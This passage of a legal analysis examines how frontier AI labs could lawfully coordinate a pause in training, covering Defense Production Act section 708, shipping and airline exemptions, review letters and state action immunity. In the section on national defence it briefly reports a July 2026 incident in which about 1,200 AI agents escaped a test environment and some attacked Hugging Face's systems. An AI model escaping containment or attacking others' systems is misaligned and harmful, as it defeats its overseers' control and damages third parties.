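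Section 708 also has a gap if a court later rules that the president had no power to approve a pause. Section 707 protects anyone who complied with a "rule, regulation, or order" under the Act that a court later strikes down. A voluntary agreement isn't obviously any of those, so labs that relied on an invalid approval could owe damages.

### The pandemic agreement of 2020

On 27 March 2020, Trump delegated his section 708 powers for the coronavirus to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, held a public drafting meeting by video in May and published the agreement on 17 August. Makers and distributors of medical supplies could then join, exchange information and coordinate under FEMA's supervision.

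But the agreement was only a framework, and the companies couldn't do much under it without a "plan of action", the statute's term for a documented method of carrying out an agreement. A plan needs the same certification and finding as the agreement. FEMA published the first plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, in early December, more than eight months after Trump's order. Plans for drugs, medical devices and other supplies followed in 2021.

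These officials were hurrying to address a danger that nobody in government disputed. FEMA later acknowledged that it may have had too few trained staff to manage its work under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A pause that responds to a model already in training can't wait eight months. If the labs want to use section 708, they should ask for the framework well before they need it and have a plan of action ready that covers what happens after a failed test.

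If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the president can personally let the sponsor skip the early consultation with the Justice Department and the FTC, but the attorney general still has to make the written finding.

The procedure is in regular use. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had approved an agreement and several plans among nuclear-fuel companies (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement*). The companies want to rebuild domestic capacity at each stage from mining to reprocessing.

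### Whether a halt to AI training fits

The government wanted competitors to cooperate on medical supplies, munitions and nuclear fuel so that the country would have more of them. The FTC likewise describes the section as a way to solve "production and distribution problems", and gives the example of making ships available to the military. A pause would be the first known agreement under the current section whose whole purpose was to produce less.

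The section's text supports a pause agreement better than its history does. Until 2009 the section tied voluntary agreements to preparedness and to expanding "productive capacity and supply". Congress removed that phrase, and an agreement now has to "help provide for the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A president could cite the incident of July 2026, in which Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. An agreement to stop training models that can break into power grids, until somebody can control them, would arguably protect the grid.

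Presidents have also read the definition of national defense broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes administrations of both parties using an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Congress is still considering whether to add public health emergencies to that definition, six years after two administrations began using the Act against a pandemic.

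However, the section's heading still refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a judge who doubts the pause will start there. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. The labs could answer that section 708 forces nobody to do anything, but their customers would reply that they never agreed to the pause.

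A pause after a failed test for hacking or weapons capabilities has a fair chance of fitting an existing statute. A general slowdown to give safety research time has a worse chance, and a slowdown to protect jobs would almost certainly not fit.

The attorney general would also have to find that nothing less restrictive than a joint stop would work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, has suggested that existing antitrust law already leaves room for cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. An official who believes that would struggle to make that finding. The labs would need to explain why shared testing, or a checkpoint that each lab passes in its own time, isn't enough. A short pause with a narrow trigger would be easier to defend on this point than a long one.

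The president's own view is a bigger obstacle than any of this, because he would have to find that a danger he calls a hoax may threaten the national defence. He could base the finding on another danger, such as the risk that foreign spies might steal the next model, but the pause would then have to be a sensible response to theft.

Hardly anyone seems to have considered this route. After President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which relied partly on the Act, a writer on an online forum described a coordinated pause and soon afterward mentioned section 708, but didn't work out how the section would apply to it. Felstead's March 2026 survey of existing tools doesn't mention the section, and neither does Just Security's argument for new legislation. Perhaps antitrust lawyers don't think of a halt as production, or perhaps they have considered this route and dismissed it.

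### The section in December 2026

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions exempt from the Act's expiry clause. Most of the rest of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The extension appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

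The definition of national defence is not one of the Act's permanent provisions. If Congress lets the Act lapse, as it did for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, section 708 survives without the definition that establishes its purpose. An approval given during a lapse would be easier to attack, so labs would be sensible to wait until the lapse ends. A House bill that would extend the expiring parts to 2031 passed its committee by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI, but according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it would not change section 708.

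### Ships, airlines and oil

Some industries have their own approval systems, and ocean shipping is the clearest example of American law letting competitors agree to supply less. Under the Shipping Act of 1984, shipping lines file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, an independent agency, and an agreement normally takes effect after 45 days unless the commission asks for more information. The lines may agree on rates and on limits to the number of voyages or the volume of cargo. The commission can ask a court to stop an agreement it thinks will unreasonably raise costs or reduce service. Customers can't collect antitrust damages for what the lines do under a filed agreement.

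The Shipping Act also provides protection that section 708 lacks. It covers a shipping line that had a reasonable basis to think its conduct fell under an agreement on file, and if an agency or court later removes the line's antitrust immunity, the line keeps that immunity for the period before the decision. Labs asking Congress for an approval statute should copy both clauses.

Airlines need a positive decision from the Department of Transportation, which can approve cooperation between American and foreign airlines on international routes and exempt it from the antitrust laws. If an agreement would substantially reduce competition, the department can approve it only after finding that the agreement meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits, and that no reasonably available alternative would do so with much less harm to competition. The test resembles the attorney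 general's under section 708, but it lets the department count public benefits, which a judge cannot do under *Professional Engineers*.

After the oil shock of the 1970s, Congress created a separate procedure, still in the U.S. Code, that lets oil companies make voluntary agreements to carry out an international emergency plan and gives them immunity for doing so. Of all these systems, it comes closest to what a global pause would need, because governments first agree on a plan and companies then get permission to carry it out. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's condition that a meaningful pause needs labs "in multiple countries".

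| System | Who decides | Can it cover a cut in output? | Open to AI labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | The president's designee and the attorney general | Untested | Arguably |
| Ocean shipping | Nobody, unless the Federal Maritime Commission objects | Yes, for voyages and cargo | No |
| International airlines | Department of Transportation | Yes, if it finds enough public benefit | No |
| Oil emergencies | Federal officials, under an international plan | It covers sharing out scarce oil | No |

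### Acting before approval

In *Carnation Co. v. Pacific Westbound Conference* (1966), Carnation, which shipped evaporated milk to the Philippines, sued two groups of shipping lines for treble damages. The groups had an approved agreement that left each free to set its own rates. Carnation alleged that they also had an unapproved agreement that neither would change its rates without the other's consent. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the shipping laws of the time had replaced antitrust law in the industry.

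The Supreme Court disagreed. Congress had exempted agreements that the regulator approved, but carriers that put an unapproved agreement into effect could still face antitrust suits. The Court told the trial judge to put the case on hold while the regulator looked at the facts, rather than dismiss it, because Carnation might run out of time to sue if the case were dismissed.

The carriers' approved agreement didn't protect their separate, unapproved one. Approval of a six-month pause likewise wouldn't protect labs whose executives privately agreed to hold back in the seventh month.

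*Carnation* also helps the labs, because the Court objected to putting the unapproved agreement into effect. Shipping lines had to make an agreement before they could file it, so Congress can't have meant to punish them for reaching one. The case is good authority for signing an agreement before approval and acting on it afterward, but only under a statute that invites competitors to submit a finished agreement. Under Section 708, the government instead starts the process by calling companies together. Mondaq's primer on the section accordingly advises companies not to coordinate in reliance on it until the government has approved an agreement that includes them.

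### Rules that private companies write

A pause that a start-up can ignore isn't worth much, so the labs might ask an official not only to approve their terms but also to apply them to everyone, though the Constitution limits this.

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade groups wrote "codes of fair competition" for their industries, and President Roosevelt approved them. An approved code was exempt from the antitrust laws and bound every company in the trade, and violating it was a crime. The Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, were convicted of breaking the code for live chickens. In *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the convictions and the code system. The Court found that Congress had given the president almost no standard for deciding which codes to approve, and it said that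 delegating lawmaking to the trade groups themselves was "unknown to our law".

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court objected that the statute gave this power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated. Leading labs that decided how fast a start-up could develop AI would closely fit that description.

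Companies may still propose rules if a government official makes the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld a later coal law in 1940 because a government commission could reject or change the prices that industry boards suggested. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to calculate how much telephone carriers pay into a federal fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the result.

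Section 708 is fairly safe from this objection because it binds only those who join and gives officials a test to apply. The objection would become a problem if an agency imposed the labs' draft on outsiders unchanged. In a lawsuit over rules for outsiders, a transcript showing that the sponsor asked hard questions and rewrote the trigger would help a great deal.

One useful idea in the 1933 Act was that its antitrust exemption would last for 60 days after the Act ended. Labs can't lawfully give each other this kind of grace period.

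### What an approval can cost

Mondaq's primer found no report of an attorney general rejecting a section 708 agreement, and suggests that the agencies settle the terms beforehand. Officials would probably never formally refuse a request they dislike. They would not invite the labs to a meeting, and the labs couldn't easily challenge that in court.

Officials can also set conditions that the companies won't accept. In 2002 the Department of Transportation was ready to approve an alliance between American Airlines and British Airways if they gave up 224 weekly take-off and landing slots at London's Heathrow airport, but the airlines abandoned the plan. In 2010 the department approved a similar alliance in return for four daily pairs of slots.

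Approval can end for reasons the companies don't control. In September 2025 the department ordered Delta and Aeromexico to unwind their joint venture, largely because of how the Mexican government had treated foreign airlines at Mexico City's airport. The two airlines sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the order that November while it considered the case. Under section 708, either the sponsor or the attorney general can end or change an agreement at any time, in writing. If an agreement ends, the companies stay protected for what they did before then but not for anything they do together afterwards, so the labs would have to make their own decisions about training as soon as the notice arrived.

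An official with that power could trade approval for concessions from the labs. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take Anthropic's technology for the military without the company's consent. That threat rested on other parts of the Act, but the secretary who made it leads one of the departments most likely to sponsor a pause on national defence grounds. Politics has also influenced spending under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

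A sponsor might offer to approve a pause if the labs dropped their limits on military use, or if they let a favoured competitor finish its training run first. Antitrust law would do little about such a bargain, because under *Omni* companies keep their petitioning immunity even when they make a deal with an official. The labs can best protect themselves in their own letter, by releasing any signatory from its commitment to join if the government attaches terms that the letter doesn't list.

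## Promises not to enforce, review letters and guidance

An official without statutory power to approve a pause can still encourage one, promise not to sue over it, or publish advice about it. This will appeal to labs in a hurry because a letter is quicker to get than an Act of Congress. But these steps don't change the antitrust laws, and oil companies that relied on informal support from officials in the 1930s were criminally convicted.

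### Official encouragement in the oil industry

In the early 1930s new Texas oilfields flooded the market, and small refiners without storage tanks had to sell surplus petrol for whatever they could get. The interior secretary, Harold Ickes, administered the oil industry's code under the National Industrial Recovery Act, and in 1934 he authorised an industry committee to act against price wars. Early the next year the large companies began buying the surplus, and agreed which of them would buy from which small refiner.

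The Recovery Act ended in June 1935, but the buying went on well into 1936. The Justice Department then prosecuted, even though the same president's interior secretary had encouraged the industry to steady its prices. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. Courts still cite the case as the leading authority for the per se rule.

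The defendants had wanted to show the jury how far officials had gone along with the buying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this evidence could not justify the restraint. Government employees might have known of the programmes and "winked at them", the justices wrote, but Congress had provided one way to get immunity, the president's approval, and the companies hadn't used it. If such tacit approval were enough, "virtual volunteers" would set national policy. The justices added that even formal approval would have ended with the Recovery Act, because people who continue a conspiracy in effect renew it every day.

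The ruling applies closely to a pause. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act now offers a way to get a voluntary agreement approved. Labs that skip it and rely on a favorable remark from a cabinet secretary will be in much the same position as the oil companies.

### The TikTok letters

One participant in the 2025 forum exchange about a pause letter cited President Trump's promise not to enforce the law against TikTok as an assurance that Google didn't trust. The example soon went out of date when Google and Apple restored TikTok on 13 February 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them.

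Their earlier caution was understandable, because the law allowed a fine of up to $5,000 for each American user whose access to the app a company had supported. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was $850 billion.

The letters offered much more than the president's announcement had. In one, the U.S. Department of Justice repeated to Google that it would take no action over anything the company did between 19 January and 5 April 2025, and added that it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for that period. In a later letter, the department told Google that the company had committed no violation. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. According to AppleInsider, Apple restored the app because of the department's assurance, although the law hadn't changed.

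So an official promise can be enough to persuade a large company to act, at least when the officer who would bring the case makes it in writing. Whether the promise would hold up is less certain. Lawfare called the department's claims "astonishing in their breadth". The journalist Charlie Savage compared them with President Obama's "deferred action" for some immigrants, which officials could revoke and which didn't make anyone's presence lawful. Bondi purported to give up claims on behalf of future administrations too. Legal experts told Savage that Trump was in effect claiming a power to immunise private companies.

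No court has had to decide that, because Trump is still president. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could sue over Google's conduct in February 2025 until February 2030, about a year after the next president takes office.

### Why the same letter would do less for a pause

Only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law, so Google had only one potential plaintiff to worry about. If a lab relied on a similar letter to join a pause, the states and its own customers could still sue it.

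States do pursue antitrust cases after the federal government stops. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, but a group of states carried on. In April 2026 a federal jury found that the company had broken the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court had accepted this independence in *California v. American Stores* (1990), where California sued over a supermarket merger the day after the FTC approved it and the Court held that a judge could order the companies to split up.

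*Texas v. BlackRock* is closer to a pause because it concerns output. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which all own large stakes in competing coal producers. The states allege that the three joined climate initiatives and used their shares to press the producers into mining less coal. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the case go ahead, deciding only that the alleged conduct, if proven, could break the law. The states didn't need federal permission to sue, and the defendants' stated concern for the climate didn't get the case dismissed.

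Labs that sign a pause letter would be easier to sue than the investors, because the states wouldn't have to infer an agreement. Attorneys general from either party could sue. Some might object to a cartel of technology companies, and others to an American slowdown that helps China.

A non-enforcement promise may also expire before the liability does. Suppose the labs pause from January to June 2027 because the attorney general has promised not to sue. Prosecutors have five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring charges, so they could charge the labs until the middle of 2032. Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, so a new administration that might view the pause differently would have almost three and a half years to prosecute.

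A pardon would survive a change of president better than a promise not to enforce. But the president can pardon only federal crimes that people have already committed, so the labs would have to pause first and hope for a pardon afterwards. A pardon also wouldn't stop customers from collecting treble damages, or a state from prosecuting under its own law.

### When relying on an official is a defence

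Courts sometimes protect people who did what an official told them was lawful. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), witnesses before a state commission on subversive activities refused to answer questions after the chairman led them to believe they could invoke the privilege against self-incrimination. An Ohio statute had taken that privilege away, and the state convicted them of contempt. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions for refusals that relied on the commission's assurances, and compared Ohio's conduct to entrapment.

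The Court extended the idea to businesses in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (PICCO, 1973). The government had prosecuted a company under an 1899 statute for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers issued the permits, and for years its published regulations had treated the statute as covering only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the statute did cover the discharge, but that the company was entitled to present evidence that the regulations had misled it.

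Lower courts now generally ask whether an official responsible for the law told the defendant that the conduct was legal, whether the defendant had disclosed the facts, and whether relying on the answer was reasonable.

A promise not to sue doesn't meet this test, because a lab that receives one knows the law still applies. A statement that the pause would be lawful might meet it, and Bondi's later letters to the technology companies took roughly that form. But the labs would have trouble showing that they reasonably relied on such a statement. Amodei has written publicly that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and any competent antitrust lawyer would have told a lab the same in private.

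Even a successful reliance defence works only against the government that gave the advice. A federal official's opinion doesn't bind Texas, and the defence doesn't block suits by customers who lost money, because they didn't mislead the labs.

Congress could give review letters more legal force. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer that relies in good faith on a written ruling from the head of the Labor Department's wage division owes its workers no back pay, even if a court later finds the ruling wrong. The general antitrust statutes have no similar clause. Adding a short one to cover companies that rely on written advice from the Justice Department would make a review letter close to a formal approval.

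### Would a promise of three months' notice bind?

The same participant had suggested that the government could promise three months' notice before changing its mind, but the former lawyer doubted that a court would enforce such a promise.

He was probably right about a bare announcement. Presidents usually end executive orders with a clause saying the order creates no rights enforceable in court, and judges rarely hold the government to its employees' assurances in civil cases. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder took extra work after officials wrongly told him it wouldn't affect his disability pension. He lost six months of payments, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

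But the FTC already makes a promise much like the one the participant suggested. Companies can ask it for an advisory opinion on a plan. Under its rules, if the FTC later withdraws its advice, it will notify the company and won't take action against it for what it did in good faith, as long as the company had disclosed all the facts and stops promptly once notified.

Courts have also held the Justice Department to a written agreement in a criminal case. In 2003 the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen gave the department evidence of a cartel among operators of chemical tankers, in return for a promise not to prosecute. The next year the department accused the company of continuing the cartel after discovering it and withdrew the promise. It indicted the company in 2006. In 2007 a federal judge dismissed the indictment because the company had kept its side of the agreement.

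A notice promise for the labs would therefore work best as a signed agreement with the department that binds both sides. In that form, it might stop a federal prosecution. It would also have to cover past conduct, since three months' warning would help the labs little if the government could then sue over the previous year. Customers could still file their suit before or during the notice period.

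### Asking for a business review letter

The Justice Department has a standing procedure for companies that want to know its intentions before they act. If the labs used it, the request would go roughly like this:

1. The labs write to the head of the Antitrust Division. The division considers only proposed conduct, so they should send a draft pause letter before anyone signs it.
2. They attach the background, all the documents that would govern the pause, and a written account of any oral understandings.
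3. The division's staff ask for more information, and may talk to customers and competitors.
4. The division replies that it doesn't presently intend to challenge the plan, or that it might, or that it won't take a position.
5. The department publishes the request and the reply. The supporting documents normally follow, except for those the labs can show should stay confidential.

The division has no fixed deadline and can take months to answer, but it can choose to move faster. In the spring of 2020 it promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information it needed. Most of those requests concerned companies that wanted to get more supplies to hospitals.

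In a favourable letter, the division states only its intention on the day an official signs it, and it remains free to sue. According to the department's regulation, however, the division has never brought a criminal case after giving a favourable reply to a company that had disclosed everything. That record should reassure an executive worried about prison, but it doesn't protect the company from the FTC, the states or its customers.

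The division can also disown its advice without suing anyone. In 2015 it wrote a favourable letter about patent-licensing rules to the IEEE, an engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi. In September 2020, under a new head, it wrote again to warn against relying on the first letter as an endorsement of those rules. Officials in the next administration downgraded the second letter.

The people who would sign such a letter change often. Semafor reports that Gail Slater left as head of the division after less than a year and that Omeed Assefi became acting head. PYMNTS's *Stanley Woodward Reportedly Assumes Leadership of DOJ Antitrust Division* reports that Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, had replaced Assefi by June 2026.

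Publication is another drawback because it would give the subscribers suing the labs a description, in the labs' own words, of a proposed limit on output. Petitioning immunity should protect the request itself, but a judge might still let a jury see it as evidence of what the labs wanted. If the division declined to take a position, the labs would have taken this risk without any benefit.

### Policy statements and guidelines

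General guidance applies even to companies that never write to the Justice Department, and the labs could ask for it without describing their plans. The existing model is the cybersecurity statement that the department and the FTC published in 2014. According to Mondaq, it dealt with technical information, such as the signatures of known attacks and ways to defend against them, not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. A similar statement on AI wouldn't cover an agreement on when to resume training.

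Mondaq adds that guidance controls only the agencies' own discretion, though courts may find it persuasive in cases brought by private parties or states. Agencies can explain how they read the exemptions Congress has passed, but they can't create new ones by interpretation.

*US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to deal with threats from AI. The agencies were already conducting a wider review. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors in December 2024, and they opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. In March, Assefi said that "clear, stable guidance" for business was a critical part of vigorous enforcement, according to *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* (Eichelberger,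 2026). Comments closed in May, and the agencies had published nothing new by July, when *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter AI Central, reviewed the matter.

New guidelines modeled on the old ones would do little to help a pause. The 2000 guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. AI Central reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a 25% threshold for joint research. A pause needs nearly all the leading labs, because each will stop only if the others do. Labs that together held a fifth of the market could pause with fairly little legal risk, but the other labs would carry on. The old safety zone also excluded agreements that the per se rule covers.

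The agencies could help more by including a worked example about AI in their guidance. For instance, they might say that they would apply the rule of reason to a short delay after a model fails an independent test. Judges wouldn't have to follow the example, but they would probably consider it, since courts have few other sources to rely on.

### The view that no exemption is needed

Some officials, lawyers and executives think the labs don't need a new law. Most of them aren't talking about a pause, so they disagree with the labs' supporters in Congress less than it appears.

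At an event in New York on 17 September 2026, Woodward said that anyone from a frontier lab who had a concern "would get a meeting", but nobody had asked for one. Two days earlier, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had said that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Koenig later reported that AI companies had approached federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so someone may have asked for a meeting since. Woodward's example of permitted cooperation was the guidance on hacking. Nylen doesn't report him saying that rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI.

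Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, has argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Labs that want to pause together can't take reassurance from this, since he also thinks that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. Anyone who believes that will see a joint pause as an unnecessary limit on output, which is the easiest kind to condemn.

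Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* indicates that the talks appear to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow or halt development.

Altman's position is similar. He wants labs to start without waiting for an exemption, but each lab can do most of the work he describes alone. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, he gives the example of OpenAI writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expects to add significant capability. He says other companies should develop their own standards and that he looks forward to working with them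 on the best versions. He adds that "pacing" doesn't mean stopping. In these remarks, he doesn't claim that the labs may lawfully agree on a shared speed limit.

If the labs jointly decided how good a safety case must be before training may begin, their requirement would be close to the private standard in *Allied Tube* and would need the same independent experts and safeguards against bias.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most of the experts whose answers it published on 17 November opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Two mentioned business review letters, and one of them wanted "prompt (!)" replies. One expert preferred that the government regulate frontier AI in advance, and another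 thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

The answers are less reassuring than the majority suggests. One contributor, asked about slowing down, approves of "legitimate cooperation" but doesn't explain whether a slowdown would count. Another addresses this, and objects that the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision arguably bars anyone from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, the rule of reason can't distinguish a good pause from a bad one, and neither can guidance that applies it. This contributor still favours guidance, partly because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. But that is a drawback for a lab that has abandoned an expensive training run because of the guidance.

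The people who see no need for an exemption are probably right about joint testing and warnings about threats. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But none of them has said that the labs could safely sign a joint limit on the pace of development today.

The labs could use Woodward's open invitation to show him a draft conditional letter and ask only whether the department would challenge the signing itself, given that no lab would slow down until Congress had passed an exemption. He could answer without endorsing a pause or agreeing that AI is dangerous. A favourable reply wouldn't stop Texas from suing, but it would be the first official opinion on whether competitors may sign such a letter. If he objected, the labs would find out before signing anything.

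## Approval by US states and by other countries

If neither Congress nor the attorney general will help, the labs could seek approval from another government. A US state can shield an agreement among competitors from federal antitrust law under the doctrine of state action immunity. Several of the labs have their headquarters in California, which already regulates frontier AI.

### How a state can permit a restraint

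In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price. Growers proposed the programme, a state commission approved it, and the growers then ratified it in a referendum. Each grower had to deliver more than two-thirds of his crop to pools that the programme controlled. The Court assumed that the growers would have broken the Sherman Act if they had organised the programme themselves. But it found no sign that Congress meant the Act to stop a state from carrying out its own policy.

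Parker v. Brown fits a pause better than most precedents do, because the raisin growers in that case were limiting supply and their area produced nearly all American raisins. But the Court warned that a state can't protect people from the Sherman Act simply by authorising them to violate it.

*California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) turned that warning into a two-part test for immunity. The state must have "clearly articulated and affirmatively expressed" the restraint as its policy, and it must actively supervise what the private parties do. California required wine producers to file resale prices and forbade wholesalers to sell below those prices. The policy was clear, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, so there was no immunity.

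Officials also have to make an actual decision. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers set rates jointly, and the rates took effect unless a state regulator objected. The Court held that a regulator's unused power to object didn't count as supervision. So a state couldn't copy the 2026 federal bill, which lets labs start a pause as soon as they file a notice.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to a state dental board that had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats and nobody independent supervised it. A state "AI pacing board" with a majority of lab executives would also need independent supervision to be immune.

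### What California or New York would have to enact

A state that wanted to protect a pause would need to do roughly the following:

1. Pass a statute declaring that the state wants supervised limits on the pace of frontier AI development in place of competition. A general power to regulate AI would probably not be enough. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to read permission for a hospital monopoly into a law that let a local authority buy hospitals.
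2. Give the decision to officials with no stake in the labs, and the money to hire people who understand training runs.
3. Require the labs to submit the whole agreement, including what triggers the pause and what ends it.
4. Have the officials examine the substance, change whatever they dislike, and approve or reject the agreement in writing.
5. Keep checking. If the labs want to move a threshold or extend the pause by three months, they need a new decision.
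6. Exempt the agreement from the state's own antitrust law, which is the Cartwright Act in California and the Donnelly Act in New York.

Technical expertise may be the hardest part of state supervision. Outside evaluators can advise, but if officials approve every recommendation without understanding it, a plaintiff will argue that the state did not actually supervise.

A state could also order the labs to slow down. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a rent-control ordinance was a form of price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceilings without any agreement among the landlords. Labs that obeyed a state mandate could use the same argument without needing immunity, but the mandate would bind only the companies and activities the state could reach.

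An approved agreement could also run into trouble in other states. State action immunity is a defence to federal antitrust claims, so Texas could still sue under Texas law over a pause that California had approved. The raisin growers were all in California, but a lab based in San Francisco may train its models in data centres in several other states. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided how far one state can protect a restraint that mostly takes place in others.

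### How Washington could stop it

Congress can override state law. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026) reports that legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it. But Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws.

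If Congress passed such a ban during a state-approved pause, the state would lose its power to supervise and the labs would lose their immunity from then on.

The administration can challenge a state-run pause without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, but the department could argue in court that the pause puts too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The raisin programme survived that objection partly because it fitted federal farm policy and federal agencies had lent money to support it, whereas a pause would conflict with the present administration's policy.

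### The state legislators' letter

On 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei's essay, five state legislators called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The five included the lead sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California. The labs would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. This is almost exactly what a conditional pause letter is meant to make legal. The legislators thought government action would probably be too slow, but they did not want the framework to replace it.

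The statement gives the labs no legal protection. Five legislators can't declare state policy by themselves, and they offered no supervision, so their request fails both parts of the *Midcal* test. California's and New York's existing laws are mainly about publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, and they don't authorise competitors to agree on the pace of development. A lab also couldn't reasonably claim that the legislators misled it about antitrust law, because they didn't mention it. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* were convicted even though they had more official encouragement.

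The statement could even hurt a lab that acted on it. The legislators asked for a framework "immediately", without waiting for a change in the law, so a lab that answered "we accept" would be agreeing to a pact that isn't conditional on becoming legal. The safe reply would be to ask the same legislators for a bill.

### California's deal with four carmakers

California has made something like a pacing deal before, though it wanted companies to move faster. In July 2019, when the Trump administration was proposing to freeze emissions standards for new cars at their 2020 level, the state's air regulator announced a framework with Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen. The companies said they would cut their fleets' greenhouse gas emissions by about 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 model years.

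In late August the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four companies to ask whether they had made an illegal agreement with each other. John Elias, a career official there, later told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. In September the federal government withdrew California's permission under the Clean Air Act to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars.

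The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That August, the companies and Volvo each signed a separate binding agreement with the state.

No court ruled on the carmakers' deal, so it shows how to arrange such a deal but not whether it is legal. The carmakers' best defence was that each had dealt separately with a regulator that had its own policy. Each lab could likewise sign its own contract with California to pause after a failed test. The participation condition makes that defence harder for the labs. If California collects the signatures and tells each lab that nobody's duty begins until all have signed, a plaintiff will compare the state to Toys "R" Us. The labs could answer that the state was pursuing its own policy, and could cite the tobacco case *Bedell* to claim petitioning immunity.

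The deal also didn't depend on every carmaker joining. In October 2019 General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in the litigation over California's powers. The four carmakers in the deal could still build cleaner cars without them, but a pause by four labs loses much of its value if a fifth doesn't pause.

### Why an American exemption stops at the border

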